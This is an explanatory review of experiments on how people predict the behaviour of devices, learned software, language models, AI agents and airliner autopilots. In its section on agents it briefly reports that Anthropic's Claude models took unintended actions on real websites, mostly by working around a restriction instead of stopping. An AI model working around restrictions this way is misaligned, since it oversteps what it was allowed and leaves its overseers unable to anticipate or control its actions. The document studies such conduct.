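The diagram group had received an entertaining story, some invented engineering, and a description of which parts were connected, all together. Kieras (1984), in *A Simulation Model for Procedure Inference From a Mental Model*, separated these by giving each of thirty people one of four introductions to the panel. He then counted the actions they needed to work out each procedure.

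People who learned the connections along with the *Star Trek* story needed an average of 6.3 actions. Another group also averaged 6.3 after learning the same connections without the story or the engineering, with the phaser bank called a "pulser" and the accumulators called "activators".

A third group got the story and the theory without the connections. They read about matter and antimatter, dilithium crystals and the rings of energy in which the ship stored its power, and they studied a diagram that left out the controls. After passing a required test on this material, they needed 17.7 actions on average, which was not significantly fewer than the 24.3 needed by people who had learned nothing about how the panel worked.

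The last two groups had only five people each, so the experiment could easily have missed a modest benefit from the theory, but it is very unlikely to have missed one as large as the benefit from the connections.

Useful structural knowledge can therefore be shallow. Kieras and Bovair had already argued that a device model helps only if it lets a person infer how to operate the device, and that it can do this even if it is superficial and incomplete. The useful fact about a household thermostat is that it is a switch rather than a valve. In many older thermostats, a strip of two metals works the switch by bending as it warms. Knowing this is also structural knowledge, but it doesn't help anyone decide where to set the dial.

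Frank Halasz and Thomas Moran found a similar pattern in *Mental Models and Problem Solving in Using a Calculator* (1983). They taught beginners to use a calculator that takes the numbers before the operation, so adding 3 and 4 means pressing 3, Enter, 4, plus. Some people learned only the keystrokes for typical problems. Others also learned that the calculator keeps its numbers in a stack, with the newest on top, and that each operation replaces the top two numbers with the result. The two groups did about equally well on routine problems, but the people who knew about the stack did better on unfamiliar ones.

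Suppose, for example, that someone enters 2, 3 and 4 and then presses plus and times. A person who knows about the stack can work out that plus turns the 3 and 4 into 7, that the 2 is still below it, and that times will give 14. Someone who has memorised keystrokes can predict the result only if the sequence resembles one they know.

Both sets of experiments suggest that the useful knowledge is what the controls act on and how the effect travels from there to the result the person wants. This knowledge saves little effort on familiar tasks and helps mainly when something breaks or a new problem turns up. A test of routine operation would therefore miss most of its value, and people could pass a test of theory by knowing about dilithium crystals without knowing how the controls produce the result.

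### Why people's own ratings mislead

*The Misunderstood Limits of Folk Science* (2002), by Leonid Rozenblit and Frank Keil, gives a strong reason to doubt operators' own reports of how well they understand a system. According to *Understanding, fast and shallow*, Rozenblit and Keil taught people to use a seven-point scale of understanding and asked them to rate how well they understood 48 items, such as zippers and can openers. The participants then had to write out, step by step, how four of the items worked. Afterwards, they rated their understanding lower.

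Rozenblit and Keil used the term "illusion of explanatory depth" for the gap between how well people think they understand something and how well they do. The gap was larger for mechanisms than for the plots of films, procedures such as cooking pasta, or facts such as the names of capital cities. So people are more realistic about whether they can carry out a sequence of steps than about whether they understand how a mechanism works.

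People may overrate their understanding of a device because they answer an easier question than the one they were asked. *Subjective Understanding is Reduced by Mechanistic Framing* suggests that they may confuse knowing how to operate a device with knowing how its parts produce its behaviour, partly because everyday English uses the same words for both. Someone who asks how a Bluetooth speaker works usually wants to know how to connect a phone to it, not how short-range radio works. People may also feel they know an answer when it is easy to look up. *Illusions of Understanding in the Sciences* extends this to answers that people can get by asking an AI. An operator with a good manual nearby might overrate their own knowledge for the same reason.

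Even a more accurate rating of people's understanding would be a poor guide to how well they can predict what a device will do. Most people who can't explain how a zipper works can still predict what it will do when they pull the tab, and someone who can explain it may not foresee that it will catch on the lining of a coat. A rating mixes knowledge that helps with the next prediction and knowledge that doesn't. It also doesn't show which predictions will be wrong, and those are the ones that matter to an operator. Asking people what a device will do in a particular case avoids both problems.

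### Recommenders and writing assistants

By the 2010s researchers were asking the same questions about software that learns from data. For *Tell Me More?* (2012), Kulesza, Stumpf and colleagues built an internet radio service that chose songs and let listeners correct it, for example by telling it to avoid certain styles. Sixty-two people used it over five days. All of them had a 15-minute lesson on the controls, and half had another 15 minutes on how the service worked, including how it judged whether two artists were similar from the words people used to describe them.

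The researchers measured understanding with six multiple-choice questions. In each, participants chose which of four actions would best achieve a goal, such as hearing more artists like the Beatles. Confident right answers scored highest and confident wrong ones lowest, so someone who was confident but mistaken could get a negative score. The group with the longer lesson scored higher at both the start and the end of the study. Neither group's average changed significantly in between, even though everyone had been asked to use the service for at least two hours.

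The longer lesson took twice as much time, so some of the benefit may have come from extra teaching of any kind. But its content fits the results from Arizona. Kulesza and colleagues chose it by going through everything a listener could do to the service and explaining how the service would respond. The people whose understanding improved most over the five days were also more likely to get the service working to their satisfaction. Their satisfaction may have led to the better understanding, though, since people who enjoy a service may explore it more.

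*Too Much, Too Little, or Just Right?* (Kulesza, Stumpf and colleagues, 2013) examined how far an explanation can be simplified by varying how truthful and how complete it was. The study used a new music recommender that combined the votes of 100 decision trees, which are branching lists of yes-or-no tests on features such as tempo. Some people saw explanations based on the real trees, some saw a single tree that approximated them, and some saw an approximation that used only one feature. The explanations also differed in how much of the rest of the process they covered.

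People given the fullest and most accurate explanation got three of the four highest scores, and only they correctly described how the system chose songs. The researchers had expected an intermediate explanation to work best, because the fullest one might overwhelm people. Very simplified explanations demanded more mental effort and lost people's trust. These results are only suggestive, because the study had seventeen participants spread over four versions. The scores counted correct and incorrect statements about the recommender, and a person could describe it well without being able to predict the next song.

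In *From Use to Oversight*, Rismani, Blodgett and colleagues (2026) found a possible drawback of structural knowledge. They asked 48 people who knew little about AI writing tools to write a job application letter in up to twenty minutes, using an assistant that suggested the next sentence. Half watched a four-minute video on how to use the assistant. The others watched a nine-minute video that also explained how a language model produced the suggestions and how the software filtered them. The researchers had set up the assistant so that two of every five suggestions contained a spelling or grammar mistake.

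The people who saw the longer video knew more about how the assistant worked, but their finished letters contained more errors. About 23 per cent of the suggestions they accepted were faulty, compared with 15 per cent in the other group. Rismani and colleagues suggest that learning how the assistant worked may have made people trust it too much.

That explanation is possible, but the evidence for it is fairly weak. The difference between 23 and 15 per cent was not statistically significant. A related measure, faulty suggestions accepted per word of the letter, did differ significantly, but it came from an exploratory analysis with no correction for multiple comparisons. In an eight-person pilot, the difference went the other way, with 11 per cent for people who learned how the assistant worked and 22 per cent for those who didn't. Native English speakers made up two-thirds of the group shown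 the short video but only 42 per cent of the group shown the long one. The researchers checked whether this affected which suggestions people accepted, but report no such check for errors in the finished letters. Both groups also did much better than someone choosing at random, who would have picked a faulty suggestion 40 per cent of the time.

The evidence better supports a weaker conclusion, that five more minutes of explanation did not make people better at catching errors. The researchers had planted the mistakes in a separate step, so knowing how a language model continues a sentence could not help anyone predict them. Kieras's experiment suggests that this is why the extra explanation did not help. Telling people that two in five suggestions would contain a mistake might have been more useful, and would have taken a few seconds.

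### From the laboratory to an operator's job

Most of these experiments scored people on how they operated or described a device. Few had people predict what the device would do, whereas later experiments on image classifiers and similar systems usually do. People can work out which button to press by prediction, but they can also find it by trial and error, as the rote group did.

The participants were mostly students and other young adults who spent between an hour and a few days with an unfamiliar device. They had only that device to attend to, and their mistakes had no consequences. They were under little pressure, apart from the time limit on the application letters. Kieras and Bovair asked the diagram group to pretend that the ship was under attack, but these volunteers could still stop and trace the flow of power through the diagram. A driver can't do that when cruise control has just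 stopped detecting the car ahead.

The panel also worked by the same rules a week later, whereas a writing assistant may have changed by then because its makers keep updating it. Rismani and colleagues point out that a user's mental model can quickly go out of date.

Size may be the greatest difference, since the panel had ten situations to learn and an airliner's autopilot has far more. Kieras and Bovair warned that a very complex system might need a model so complex that learning it would give no advantage.

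## Experiments on predicting systems that learn from data

Kieras and Bovair's panel had so few parts that a volunteer could trace the flow of power through all of them. Software that learns from data may contain billions of adjustable numbers, called parameters, and nobody can trace an output back through them by hand. Yet people predict some of this software very well and do little better than chance with some far simpler programs. Most research on why this happens has used price estimators, text classifiers and social media feeds, which are easier to study than drones.

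### How to measure prediction

Many of these experiments use a test called forward simulation, in which a person sees an input and predicts the system's output. In a variant called counterfactual simulation, the person sees both the input and the output, then predicts how the system would respond if the input were different. An operator makes the same kind of prediction when judging whether a drone that stopped in thick dust would have kept flying in clear air.

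*Towards a Unified Framework for Evaluating Explanations* (2024) gives an example of both forward and counterfactual tests. A program analyzes five consecutive actions by a student using educational software and labels the student as "gaming the system" or not. Gaming the system includes clicking through hints to get the answer. In the forward test, participants see a grid of 24 features for each of the five actions and predict the program's label. In the counterfactual test, they also see the label and choose from a list the one change that would reverse it, such as removing a feature from the fourth action.

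Scores on these tests are easy to misread without knowing what guessing would score. In *Interpretable Models for Understanding Immersive Simulations* (2019), the best scores were 83 per cent on a forward simulation test and 82 per cent on a simpler test. Guessing would have scored 20 per cent on the forward simulation test, which offered five possible answers, and 50 per cent on the simpler test, which offered two.

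A bigger problem is that a person can predict an accurate system without knowing anything about it. Suppose an image recogniser correctly names what is in 95 per cent of photographs, and a person can do so for all of them. The person can predict 95 per cent of the recogniser's outputs just by giving the right answer each time. The other 5 per cent are the recogniser's mistakes, which an operator most needs to foresee.

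In *Evaluating Explainable AI*, Hase and Bansal (2020) chose inputs so that the system was right on half of them and wrong on the rest. Anyone who simply gave the true answer would then score 50 per cent. Hase and Bansal also measured how well people predicted the system before seeing any explanations. In the forward test, they used new inputs after the explanations, because some explanations reveal the output for the input they explain.

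### What people gain from seeing inside a model

Poursabzi-Sangdeh, Wortman Vaughan and colleagues (2018), in *Manipulating and Measuring Model Interpretability*, tested whether people predict a model better when they can see how it works. They recruited 1,250 people, most of whom estimated the prices of New York apartments with help from a model fitted to past sales. The simplest version of the model was this formula:

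price = $350,000 × bathrooms + $1,000 × square feet − $260,000

Some people saw this formula, and others saw a version that also used six more features, such as the distance to the subway. Two other groups used the same models without seeing the formulas. Both models gave the same rounded prices for the ten ordinary apartments in the test, so the groups differed only in what they knew about the model.

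People who saw the short formula predicted the model's prices best, followed by those who saw no formula, and then those who saw the long one. Knowing how the model worked helped when people could do the sum in their heads, and otherwise seems to have made their predictions worse. A second experiment, with 750 people and prices a tenth as high, gave the same results.

The researchers also included an apartment that the model would misprice. The formula adds $350,000 for every bathroom, however few bedrooms there are, so it valued a small one-bedroom apartment with three bathrooms at about $1.5 million. People who had seen a formula made smaller corrections to this price than people who hadn't, even though they understood the model better, or at least had more information about it.

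Poursabzi-Sangdeh and colleagues suggest that people who were busy with the numbers didn't notice the odd layout. People who couldn't see the formula apparently assumed that the model would account for the layout, so they expected a lower price than it gave, but this mistake may have kept their own estimates closer to a sensible price.

Two more experiments support part of this explanation. In one, 1,000 people gave their own estimates for every apartment before they saw the model, and those who saw its formula were no worse at correcting the model's mistakes than those who did not. In the other, some of 800 people saw a notice that the apartment had an unusual combination of bedrooms and bathrooms. The notice improved their estimates. Seeing the formula still made estimates worse among people who did not get the notice, but it made no significant difference among those who did.

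A single sentence about the apartment therefore helped people more than a complete account of the model. The researchers, however, had found the three-bathroom problem by reading the formula. Someone who knows a system's structure and has time to look for weak points can find where it will fail, but the participants were trying to price apartments.

Most learned systems cannot be written as a short formula, so researchers have developed software that generates explanations of individual decisions. Hase and Bansal compared five such methods in tests with 32 trained undergraduates, who gave 2,166 answers. One classifier labelled film reviews as positive or negative, and another estimated from census records whether people earned more than $50,000 a year. Without explanations, the students correctly predicted about 63 per cent of the decisions on reviews and 71 per cent of those on census records.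 The table shows how the explanations changed these figures, in percentage points, with statistically significant results in bold.

| Explanation | Film reviews | Census records | Forward tests | Counterfactual tests |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LIME: the features that mattered most, with weights | +1.0 | **+11.3** | +5.7 | +5.3 |
| Anchor: a rule that nearly guarantees the same decision | +1.7 | +5.0 | +0.9 | +5.7 |
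| Prototype: the most similar known example | +3.7 | +1.7 | −2.6 | **+9.5** |
| Decision boundary: a series of small changes that reverses the decision | −1.9 | +5.3 | −0.9 | +2.5 |
| All four combined | +3.8 | +0.3 | −2.1 | +7.4 |

Even the two clear successes need some caution, because about one of the table's twenty comparisons would pass the usual significance test by chance if none of the explanations worked. But the margins of error were around ten points, so the experiment could also have missed a modest benefit from any of the methods.

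One of the failures shows why explaining a decision may not help people predict the next one. The classifier had judged a review positive, and Anchor's explanation was that the review contained the word "bittersweet". The students then had to predict the classifier's decision when "teary" replaced "bittersweet". Anchor's rule covered only reviews containing "bittersweet", so it didn't help. After seeing explanations, 7 of 13 students predicted correctly, about as many as would be expected from guessing.

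The students also rated how well each explanation showed the reasons for a decision. Hase and Bansal found no evidence that higher-rated explanations led to better predictions. This result fits the earlier evidence that people are poor judges of how well they understand a device.

### Predicting a system by recognising what it does

People may not need an explanation if they already understand the job the software does. Popowski, Vasconcelos and colleagues (2026), in *People Can Accurately Predict Behavior of Complex Algorithms*, tested this idea on 25 algorithms that decide the order of posts in a social media feed. They propose that people can predict an algorithm if, and only if, it meets three conditions:

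- It is available, meaning that the idea behind it comes readily to mind.
- It is compact, so that people can think of it as one idea rather than a collection of unrelated ones.
- It is aligned, meaning that the algorithm and the person apply the idea in the same way. (Researchers in AI safety use this word differently, for whether a system pursues the goals people intend.)

Ranking posts by their number of likes meets all three conditions, but ranking them by their number of commas fails the first because hardly anyone would think of it.

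The study had 1,250 participants, about 50 for each algorithm. Participants looked at a feed of political posts for at least a minute and tried to work out how the algorithm had ordered it. They then saw pairs of new posts and predicted which one the algorithm would rank higher. They learned whether each answer was right for ten practice pairs, but not for the thirty test pairs that followed.

On average, people predicted correctly 85 per cent of the time for algorithms that met all three conditions and 54 per cent for the rest, where guessing would be right 50 per cent of the time. People were right 79.6 per cent of the time even for the least predictable of the five algorithms that met every condition, compared with 61.6 per cent for the most predictable of the other twenty.

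The next table shows the results for each condition. The accuracy figures are calculated from the coefficients in the researchers' statistical model and describe a typical participant, so they differ slightly from the raw averages.

| Available? | Compact? | Aligned? | Algorithms | Example of what the algorithm ranks highest | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Yes | Yes | Yes | 5 | The best-written posts | 89% |
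| Yes | Yes | No | 4 | The most liked posts, with some swapped at random | 58% |
| Yes | No | Yes | 4 | Likes minus twenty times retweets, divided by views | 53% |
| No | Yes | Yes | 4 | The largest share of commas among punctuation marks | 58% |
| Yes | No | No | 2 | A mixture of four conservative values, judged unreliably | 49% |
| No | Yes | No | 2 | Posts related to winter, loosely defined | 53% |
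| No | No | Yes | 2 | A mixture of pronouns, word length and punctuation | 58% |
| No | No | No | 2 | Caring language combined with commas | 48% |

Meeting two of the conditions helped very little. The software's complexity also mattered less than one might expect. People could predict the algorithm that looked for good writing, even though it used GPT-4o, a large language model whose calculations nobody could have followed. They could not predict a program that counts commas, which a beginner could write.

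This partly answers Kieras and Bovair's worry about very complex devices. If a device does something people already understand, such as telling good writing from bad, they can use their existing concept instead of learning a complex mental model.

### Does an algorithm have to meet all three conditions?

The "if" half of the claim has strong support in this experiment, but there are several reasons to doubt the "only if" half.

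The alignment condition is partly true by definition, because a person who applies an idea differently from the algorithm will mispredict the algorithm wherever the two disagree. In some versions, the researchers also swapped posts at random, which would have limited the accuracy of even someone who knew the rule exactly. The findings about availability and compactness are more informative.

People can also predict a system correctly with a wrong idea of its rule. One participant, whose feed ranked posts by the ratio of likes, retweets and views, put the shorter post on top and was right 87 per cent of the time. Two others, whose feed ranked posts by first-person pronouns such as "I" and "me", placed posts of a certain age lower and got nearly every answer right. In all, 8 per cent of participants scored at least 80 per cent with an idea that had little or nothing to do with the real rule.

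An earlier version of the study had the same problem. People did significantly better than chance at predicting an algorithm that divided likes by views, even though the researchers had classed it as not compact. Many were using other rules that happened to give similar answers. When Popowski and colleagues repeated the test with posts chosen to remove these coincidences, accuracy fell. They left this algorithm out of the main study, partly because of the coincidences and partly because they were no longer sure that combining two features made an algorithm too complicated to count as compact.

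Removing the coincidences is a sensible way to test whether people have understood a rule, but an operator's job contains coincidences too. Someone who thinks a drone avoids dark tunnels, when it actually avoids narrow ones, will predict it well as long as the narrow tunnels are also the dark ones. Thinking of thermostats as valves worked for householders in much the same way. But the operator may predict wrongly in a cave where some narrow tunnels are lit or some dark ones are wide.

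No one told the participants the rules, and finding them was the hard part. People who worked out the rule exactly were right 97.5 per cent of the time, and those who came close were right 90 per cent of the time. Among people whose algorithm met all three conditions, 61 per cent worked out all or most of the rule, compared with fewer than 1 per cent of the others.

A sentence of instruction might therefore have made some of the "unpredictable" algorithms easy to predict. For example, someone who knows that a feed favours commas can count the commas in each post. Popowski and colleagues suggest that designers could teach people the idea behind an algorithm, but they didn't test this. Teaching would probably help less with an algorithm that isn't compact, because a person would still have to do a complicated calculation for every post.

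It is also unclear how far the results apply beyond social media. Participants always compared a post from the top eighth of the ranking with one from the bottom eighth, so they never had to choose between closely ranked posts. The algorithms stayed the same throughout and, unlike many commercial feeds, didn't adapt to individual users. The researchers also decided for themselves which algorithms met which conditions. In a less tidy setting, that could be hard to do without first seeing which algorithms people could predict.

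Popowski and colleagues didn't ask people to predict errors, which is the study's most important limit for operators. They acknowledge that predicting errors often requires knowing how the system works inside. An operator who knows that a program picks out vehicles can predict most of its outputs from knowing what a vehicle looks like, but that doesn't help the operator predict which vehicles the program will miss.

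### Learning where a system goes wrong

The error boundary is the line between the cases a system handles correctly and those it gets wrong. Bansal, Nushi and colleagues (2019), in *Beyond Accuracy*, studied what makes this line easy to learn. (The lead author is Gagan Bansal. Hase's co-author is Mohit Bansal.)

They built a game in which workers inspected objects on an assembly line with help from an imaginary AI system called Marvin. For each object, a worker could accept Marvin's verdict or press a button to compute the correct answer. Accepting a correct verdict earned 4 cents, accepting a wrong one cost 16, and computing the answer earned nothing, so accepting made money on average only if Marvin was more than 80 per cent likely to be right.

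The workers couldn't tell which objects were defective, because the researchers had made the correct answers arbitrary. They could learn only which objects Marvin tended to get wrong. For one worker, Marvin failed on every small circle. The worker first learned to distrust Marvin on small red circles, then mistakenly trusted Marvin on small blue ones, and worked out the whole pattern after about 45 rounds.

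Three properties made the pattern harder to learn:

- **More than one rule.** Workers earned less when Marvin failed on two unrelated kinds of object, such as red squares and small circles, than when it failed on one. A longer description of a single kind, such as small red circles instead of circles, didn't lower their earnings.
- **More features.** Workers generally earned less when the objects differed in more ways, because there were more possible patterns to consider.
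- **Randomness.** When Marvin failed on most of the objects in a certain group and never on others, workers still learned the pattern, though less easily. When it failed on 85 per cent of the objects in the group and 15 per cent of the rest, they hardly improved, and only about half of them made the right choice.

The last result may partly reflect the payments. If Marvin is right 85 per cent of the time, accepting its verdict earns an average of only 1 cent, compared with 4 cents when it is always right, so workers had little reason to learn when to trust it. Each version of the game also had only 25 workers, and the researchers discarded the lowest-scoring quarter to remove people who weren't trying. Some of those people may have been trying and failing, in which case the results understate how hard the patterns were to learn.

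Workers in this game made many mistakes before they understood Marvin. Learning this way would be dangerous with a weapon or a car, and it wouldn't work for a system that fails too rarely for its operator to see the pattern.

The alternative is to tell people where the system fails. In *Improving Human-AI Collaboration with Descriptions of AI Behavior*, Cabrera, Perer and Hong (2023) gave people short descriptions of how well an AI system performed on particular groups of cases. Their experiments covered fake reviews, satellite images and photographs of birds. The descriptions could make people more accurate by helping them notice the system's failures and rely on it where it did well. However, developers can describe only the failures they have already discovered.

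People can sometimes use this knowledge to prevent a failure, as well as to decide when to take over. *Brittle AI, Causal Confusion, and Bad Mental Models* (2021) describes a combat game in which players worked with AI systems designed to fail in particular situations. One system stopped attacking if there was an enemy in the bottom left of the map and the player had an odd number of marines. A player who understood this could lure the enemy elsewhere and keep using the system. An operator who knows that a drone stalls over still water can likewise send it around the water.

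Because knowing when a system will fail is so valuable, *Beyond Accuracy* and *Brittle AI* both suggest that people may sometimes work better with a less capable system if its behaviour is simpler and more consistent. The simpler system is the better choice only if people learn where it fails. Until they do, it makes more mistakes and they are no better at predicting them.

### When an update moves the errors

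When a system is updated, an operator's knowledge of where it fails can become outdated. *Updates in Human-AI Teams* (Bansal et al., 2019) found that an update can make an AI system more accurate while making the person and the system perform worse together.

Suppose, with invented numbers, that a drone scans 100 tunnels and misreads only the 20 that are full of dust. The operator knows this, checks the dusty tunnels by hand, and catches every mistake. After an update, the drone misreads only 10 tunnels, but 4 of them are dusty and 6 are clear. The operator still checks only the dusty tunnels, so he or she misses 6 mistakes.

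| | Before the update | After the update |
|---|---|---|
| Tunnels the scanner misreads | 20 | 10 |
| Misread tunnels that the operator checks | 20 | 4 |
| Mistakes that get through | 0 | 6 |

The researchers measure an update's compatibility as the share of cases the old version got right that the new version also gets right, which in this example is 74 out of 80, or 92.5 per cent. Standard machine-learning methods did not produce compatible updates when they tested them on three high-stakes tasks. They proposed penalising new errors more heavily during training, which lets developers choose how much accuracy to give up for compatibility.

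After a compatible update, an operator can safely keep relying on what they have already learned, but they won't know about the improvements unless someone tells them. If the new scanner could read every dusty tunnel and made no new mistakes, an operator who hadn't been told would go on checking 20 tunnels for no reason.

### Language models

A language model can attempt almost any task a person can put into words, so nobody can learn where it fails one case at a time. People have to use a few of its answers to judge what else it can do. Vafa, Rambachan and Mullainathan (2024), in *Do Large Language Models Perform the Way People Expect?*, collected 19,000 examples of such judgements across 79 tasks. They found that people generalise in consistent ways that software could learn to predict.

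A language model that does one task well may fail at another that people expect it to do equally well. Someone who sees a model answer a difficult question about tax law may expect it to add up a column of figures correctly, because a human expert could do both. Vafa and colleagues found that when the stakes were high, more capable models such as GPT-4 could do worse than weaker ones on the tasks people chose to give them. A plausible reason is that a few impressive answers led people to trust the more capable models with tasks they couldn't do, whereas a weaker model's early mistakes would have made people more cautious.

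Companies have since replaced these models with far better ones, which would make fewer mistakes on the same tasks. The remaining mistakes may not be easier to predict, because people would have fewer examples to learn from.

Unlike the classifiers in the earlier experiments, a language model can explain its own answers. In *Do Models Explain Themselves?* (2023), Yanda Chen and colleagues tested whether people can use these explanations to predict the model's answers to related questions. For example, if a model explains that eagles can fly because all birds can, a person would expect it to answer that penguins can fly too. They found that the explanations were often a poor guide to the model's other answers, and that more convincing explanations were no more accurate.

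Later results are more encouraging. In *A Positive Case for Faithfulness* (2026), Harry Mayne and colleagues tested 18 newer models and found that the models' explanations made their answers to related questions easier to predict, although some explanations were seriously misleading. Other language models made these predictions, and a person might benefit less from the same explanations, especially with little time to read them.

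### Agents

AI agents are systems, now usually built on language models, that carry out a task in many steps, such as running programs and using websites. They are harder to predict than a model that answers one question because each step changes the situation for the next. As with the drone at a series of junctions, a small chance of a wrong prediction at each step adds up over a long task.

Popowski and colleagues' conditions suggest another difficulty, although they didn't study agents. Most people probably expect an agent to do what they asked. That expectation is available and compact, but the agent may interpret the request differently, especially when something gets in its way. In *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use* (October 2026), Anthropic reported that its Claude models took unintended actions on real websites, in most cases by working around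 a restriction instead of stopping. Anthropic built and tested these models itself, so even a developer's knowledge was not enough to anticipate what they would do.

People who use agents regularly seem to stop checking every step. Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (February 2026) examined how people supervised Claude Code, an agent that writes and runs software. New users let it work without approving each action in about 20 per cent of sessions, and experienced users did so in more than 40 per cent. But experienced users also interrupted it more often, in about 9 per cent of turns, compared with 5 per cent for new users.

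Experienced users may have learned which actions are likely to go wrong and focused on those. That would be the kind of functional knowledge that helped workers in the game with Marvin. But there are simpler explanations. Users who approve every action can stop the agent by refusing, so they have less need to interrupt it. Experienced users may also give the agent harder tasks, and people who found it too unpredictable may have stopped using it before becoming experienced.

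Researchers could test whether users learn to predict an agent by pausing it at random points and asking its user to write down what it will do next. Records of what people did can't answer this question, because they don't show what people expected. If experienced users predicted more accurately than new ones on the same tasks, and particularly on the steps where the agent was about to make a mistake, that would be good evidence that they had learned from experience.

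## Studies of airline pilots and cockpit automation

An airliner's autopilot should be much easier to predict than a language model. It follows rules its designers wrote down, it does the same thing every time it is in the same state, and its operators train for years. Because the autopilot itself is highly predictable, a pilot's wrong prediction probably comes from what the pilot knows, what the cockpit shows, or what is happening on the flight.

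### How the flight management system works

The flight management system is the computer that flies most of an airline journey. Before departure, pilots use a keyboard and a small screen to enter a route with altitudes and speeds, which the computer stores on many separate pages. In its most automatic modes, the system flies this plan and calculates where to start descending. If an air traffic controller asks for something different, pilots can dial a single heading, altitude or speed into a panel and choose a simpler mode that follows only that target. Abbreviations on the main flight display show which modes are active. The mode can change when a pilot selects a new one, but also automatically when the aircraft reaches a target or nears a safety limit.

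The rules a flight computer follows can combine to produce behaviour that the crew does not expect. *Cognitive Engineering in Aerospace Application* (Sarter and Woods, 1993) describes a case in which no equipment failed. A Boeing 737 crew had planned to cruise at 31,000 feet, but a controller told them to level off at 29,000, and they did not change the cruising altitude stored in the computer. When they reached the point where the display showed the descent should begin, the aircraft stayed level and slowed from 280 knots to 190. The crew eventually started the descent themselves, and the aircraft dived at 6,000 feet a minute to get back to its planned path.

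### What 737 pilots could predict

Nadine Sarter and David Woods, then at Ohio State University, surveyed one airline's 737 pilots. Two-thirds of those who replied said the automation still surprised them, and 45 per cent said it had modes or features they did not understand. Only 135 of the 887 pilots replied, so pilots who had been surprised may be over-represented.

The largest group of reports, 63, involved the vertical navigation modes, which fly the planned climbs and descents. Another 28 described mode changes that the pilot had not commanded. In 54 more, the computer rejected what pilots typed, mostly because the airline was using three slightly different versions of the software. Each version followed its own rules consistently, but a pilot who changed aircraft could find that a familiar entry no longer worked.

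A survey can only collect surprises that pilots noticed and remembered. For a study published in 1994, Sarter and Woods therefore built a simulated flight around the problems they had found. Twenty pilots flew it one at a time from Los Angeles to San Francisco, which took about an hour. Fourteen had flown automated airliners for an average of about 1,000 hours, and six were just finishing their training. An instructor played both the second pilot and the air traffic controller, while an observer introduced faults. The researchers also asked the pilots what the system would do next, or how they would handle an event that the simulator did not show.

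Fewer than six of the twenty pilots had difficulty with routine tasks such as changing the route, but most had trouble with the tasks in this table.

| Task | What the pilot needed to know | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Say how to abandon a take-off at 40 knots | The autothrottle, which controls engine power, will push the throttles forward again unless the pilot switches it off | 4 switched it off; 16 did not mention it |
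| Predict the two main autothrottle labels during take-off | One label appears as power builds up, the other at 64 knots | 5 predicted both, 12 predicted one, 3 predicted neither |
| Say when the mode for abandoning a landing becomes available | It becomes available below 2,000 feet | 5 knew the height; 8 knew only that height mattered |
| Leave the approach mode once the aircraft is following the radio beams to the runway | Three methods work, and several obvious ones do not | 3 knew all three; 7 knew none |

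The pilots' answers to the take-off question are the most revealing. Until the aircraft reaches 64 knots, the autothrottle sets take-off power, so if a pilot pulls the throttles back and lets go, they advance again. Above that speed, they stay where the pilot puts them. Most of the pilots described a procedure that would have worked at 80 knots but not at 40. Some said afterwards that they could have held the throttles back by hand, but Sarter and Woods doubted that a pilot who didn't expect the throttles to move would think to do so.

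Sarter and Woods reported that 13 of the 16 pilots did not understand how the autothrottle behaves during take-off. The other three did, but remembered to switch it off only when the researchers asked about it directly. Psychologists call this inert knowledge, meaning that a person can state a fact but does not use it when it is needed. Sarter and Woods had seen the same thing while watching ten crews train on the 737. A trainee could describe what the autothrottle did during a normal take-off but still struggle to say what it would do in an abandoned one.

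The experienced pilots did much better than the trainees on only three tasks, although with six trainees the study could easily have missed smaller differences. On one of those three, 5 of the 14 experienced pilots still could not say what the system would do if they set too steep a climb. It switches to another mode to keep a safe speed. Several pilots had not realised they had such gaps, and one commented, "I never knew that I did not know this."

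Experience changed which modes pilots chose. When the instructor asked them to join a new course soon after take-off, 13 of the 14 experienced pilots used the panel, while five of the six trainees reprogrammed the computer. At 29,000 feet, where they had more time, most of the experienced pilots used the computer. The panel takes less attention, and its modes mostly respond to direct commands instead of following a stored plan. An operator can therefore make a system easier to predict by using fewer of its functions, without understanding the others any better.

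### Not knowing and not remembering

A pilot who fails to predict what an autopilot will do may never have learned the rule it follows, or may have failed to recall that rule while busy flying. Mauro and colleagues removed the distraction of flying by using a questionnaire, which described five cases of surprising autopilot behavior and asked airline pilots what had caused them. They used answers from 178 pilots, each of whom saw three of the five cases.

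| What the aircraft did | Main reason | Pilots who gave only acceptable explanations |
|---|---|---|
| Overshot the radio beam leading to the runway | It met the beam at too sharp an angle to turn in time | 83% |
| Kept climbing without levelling off after the pilot selected a new, lower altitude | It had already entered its levelling-off mode, in which it did not respond to the new altitude | 49% |
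| Did not turn just after take-off | The system holds the take-off course until the aircraft reaches a certain height | 48% |
| Did not turn towards a newly assigned runway | The change left a gap in the stored route | 29% |
| Missed an altitude limit during descent | The computer's calculations, which pilots cannot see, depend on position, height and speed | 21% |

Pilots were best at explaining a surprise that also happens in manual flight. A pilot who has overshot a course by turning too late can apply that experience to the autopilot. The two surprises that pilots explained worst depend on how the computer stores and uses data, which has no equivalent in manual flight. Popowski and colleagues found something similar with social media feeds, which people predicted well when the algorithm used a concept they already had.

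These pilots knew that something odd had happened and could think about it without an aircraft to control. If they still could not explain it, they probably would not have foreseen it in flight. The percentages may somewhat understate the pilots' understanding, though, because some of the surprises did not apply to the aircraft a given pilot flew. Total flying experience, experience with automation and the source of a pilot's training all failed to predict who would do well.

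Ignorance is harder to tell from forgetting in records of real flights than in a simulator, where a researcher can stop and ask the pilot, as Sarter and Woods did. An article from the Flight Safety Foundation, an aviation safety charity, describes a review that found inadequate knowledge of the automation in about 42 per cent of selected flights. That figure includes flights whose pilots may have known the relevant fact but could not recall it.

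The two problems need different training. Pilots who have never learned that the autothrottle will push the throttles forward need to be told, while those who know this but don't think of it need to practise abandoning take-offs at low speed. Sarter and Woods found that the training they watched relied on "recipes" for particular tasks, which helps with neither problem once a flight departs from the recipe. Randy Mumaw of Boeing made a similar criticism in a conference talk, *What's it doing now?* (Mumaw, 2000). He said that training concentrated on how to operate the automation and should cover more of why it behaves as it does and when to use each mode. He wanted pilots to learn a "simple but complete" mental model by working through realistic situations, but had not yet tested whether this plan would improve their performance.

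### Not looking

A pilot who knows every rule of the automation can still mispredict the aircraft after missing a mode change. The Flight Safety Foundation (2008) cites Boeing research in which pilots did not detect 30 to 40 per cent of the mode changes on the main flight display, even though a green box briefly appears around each new label.

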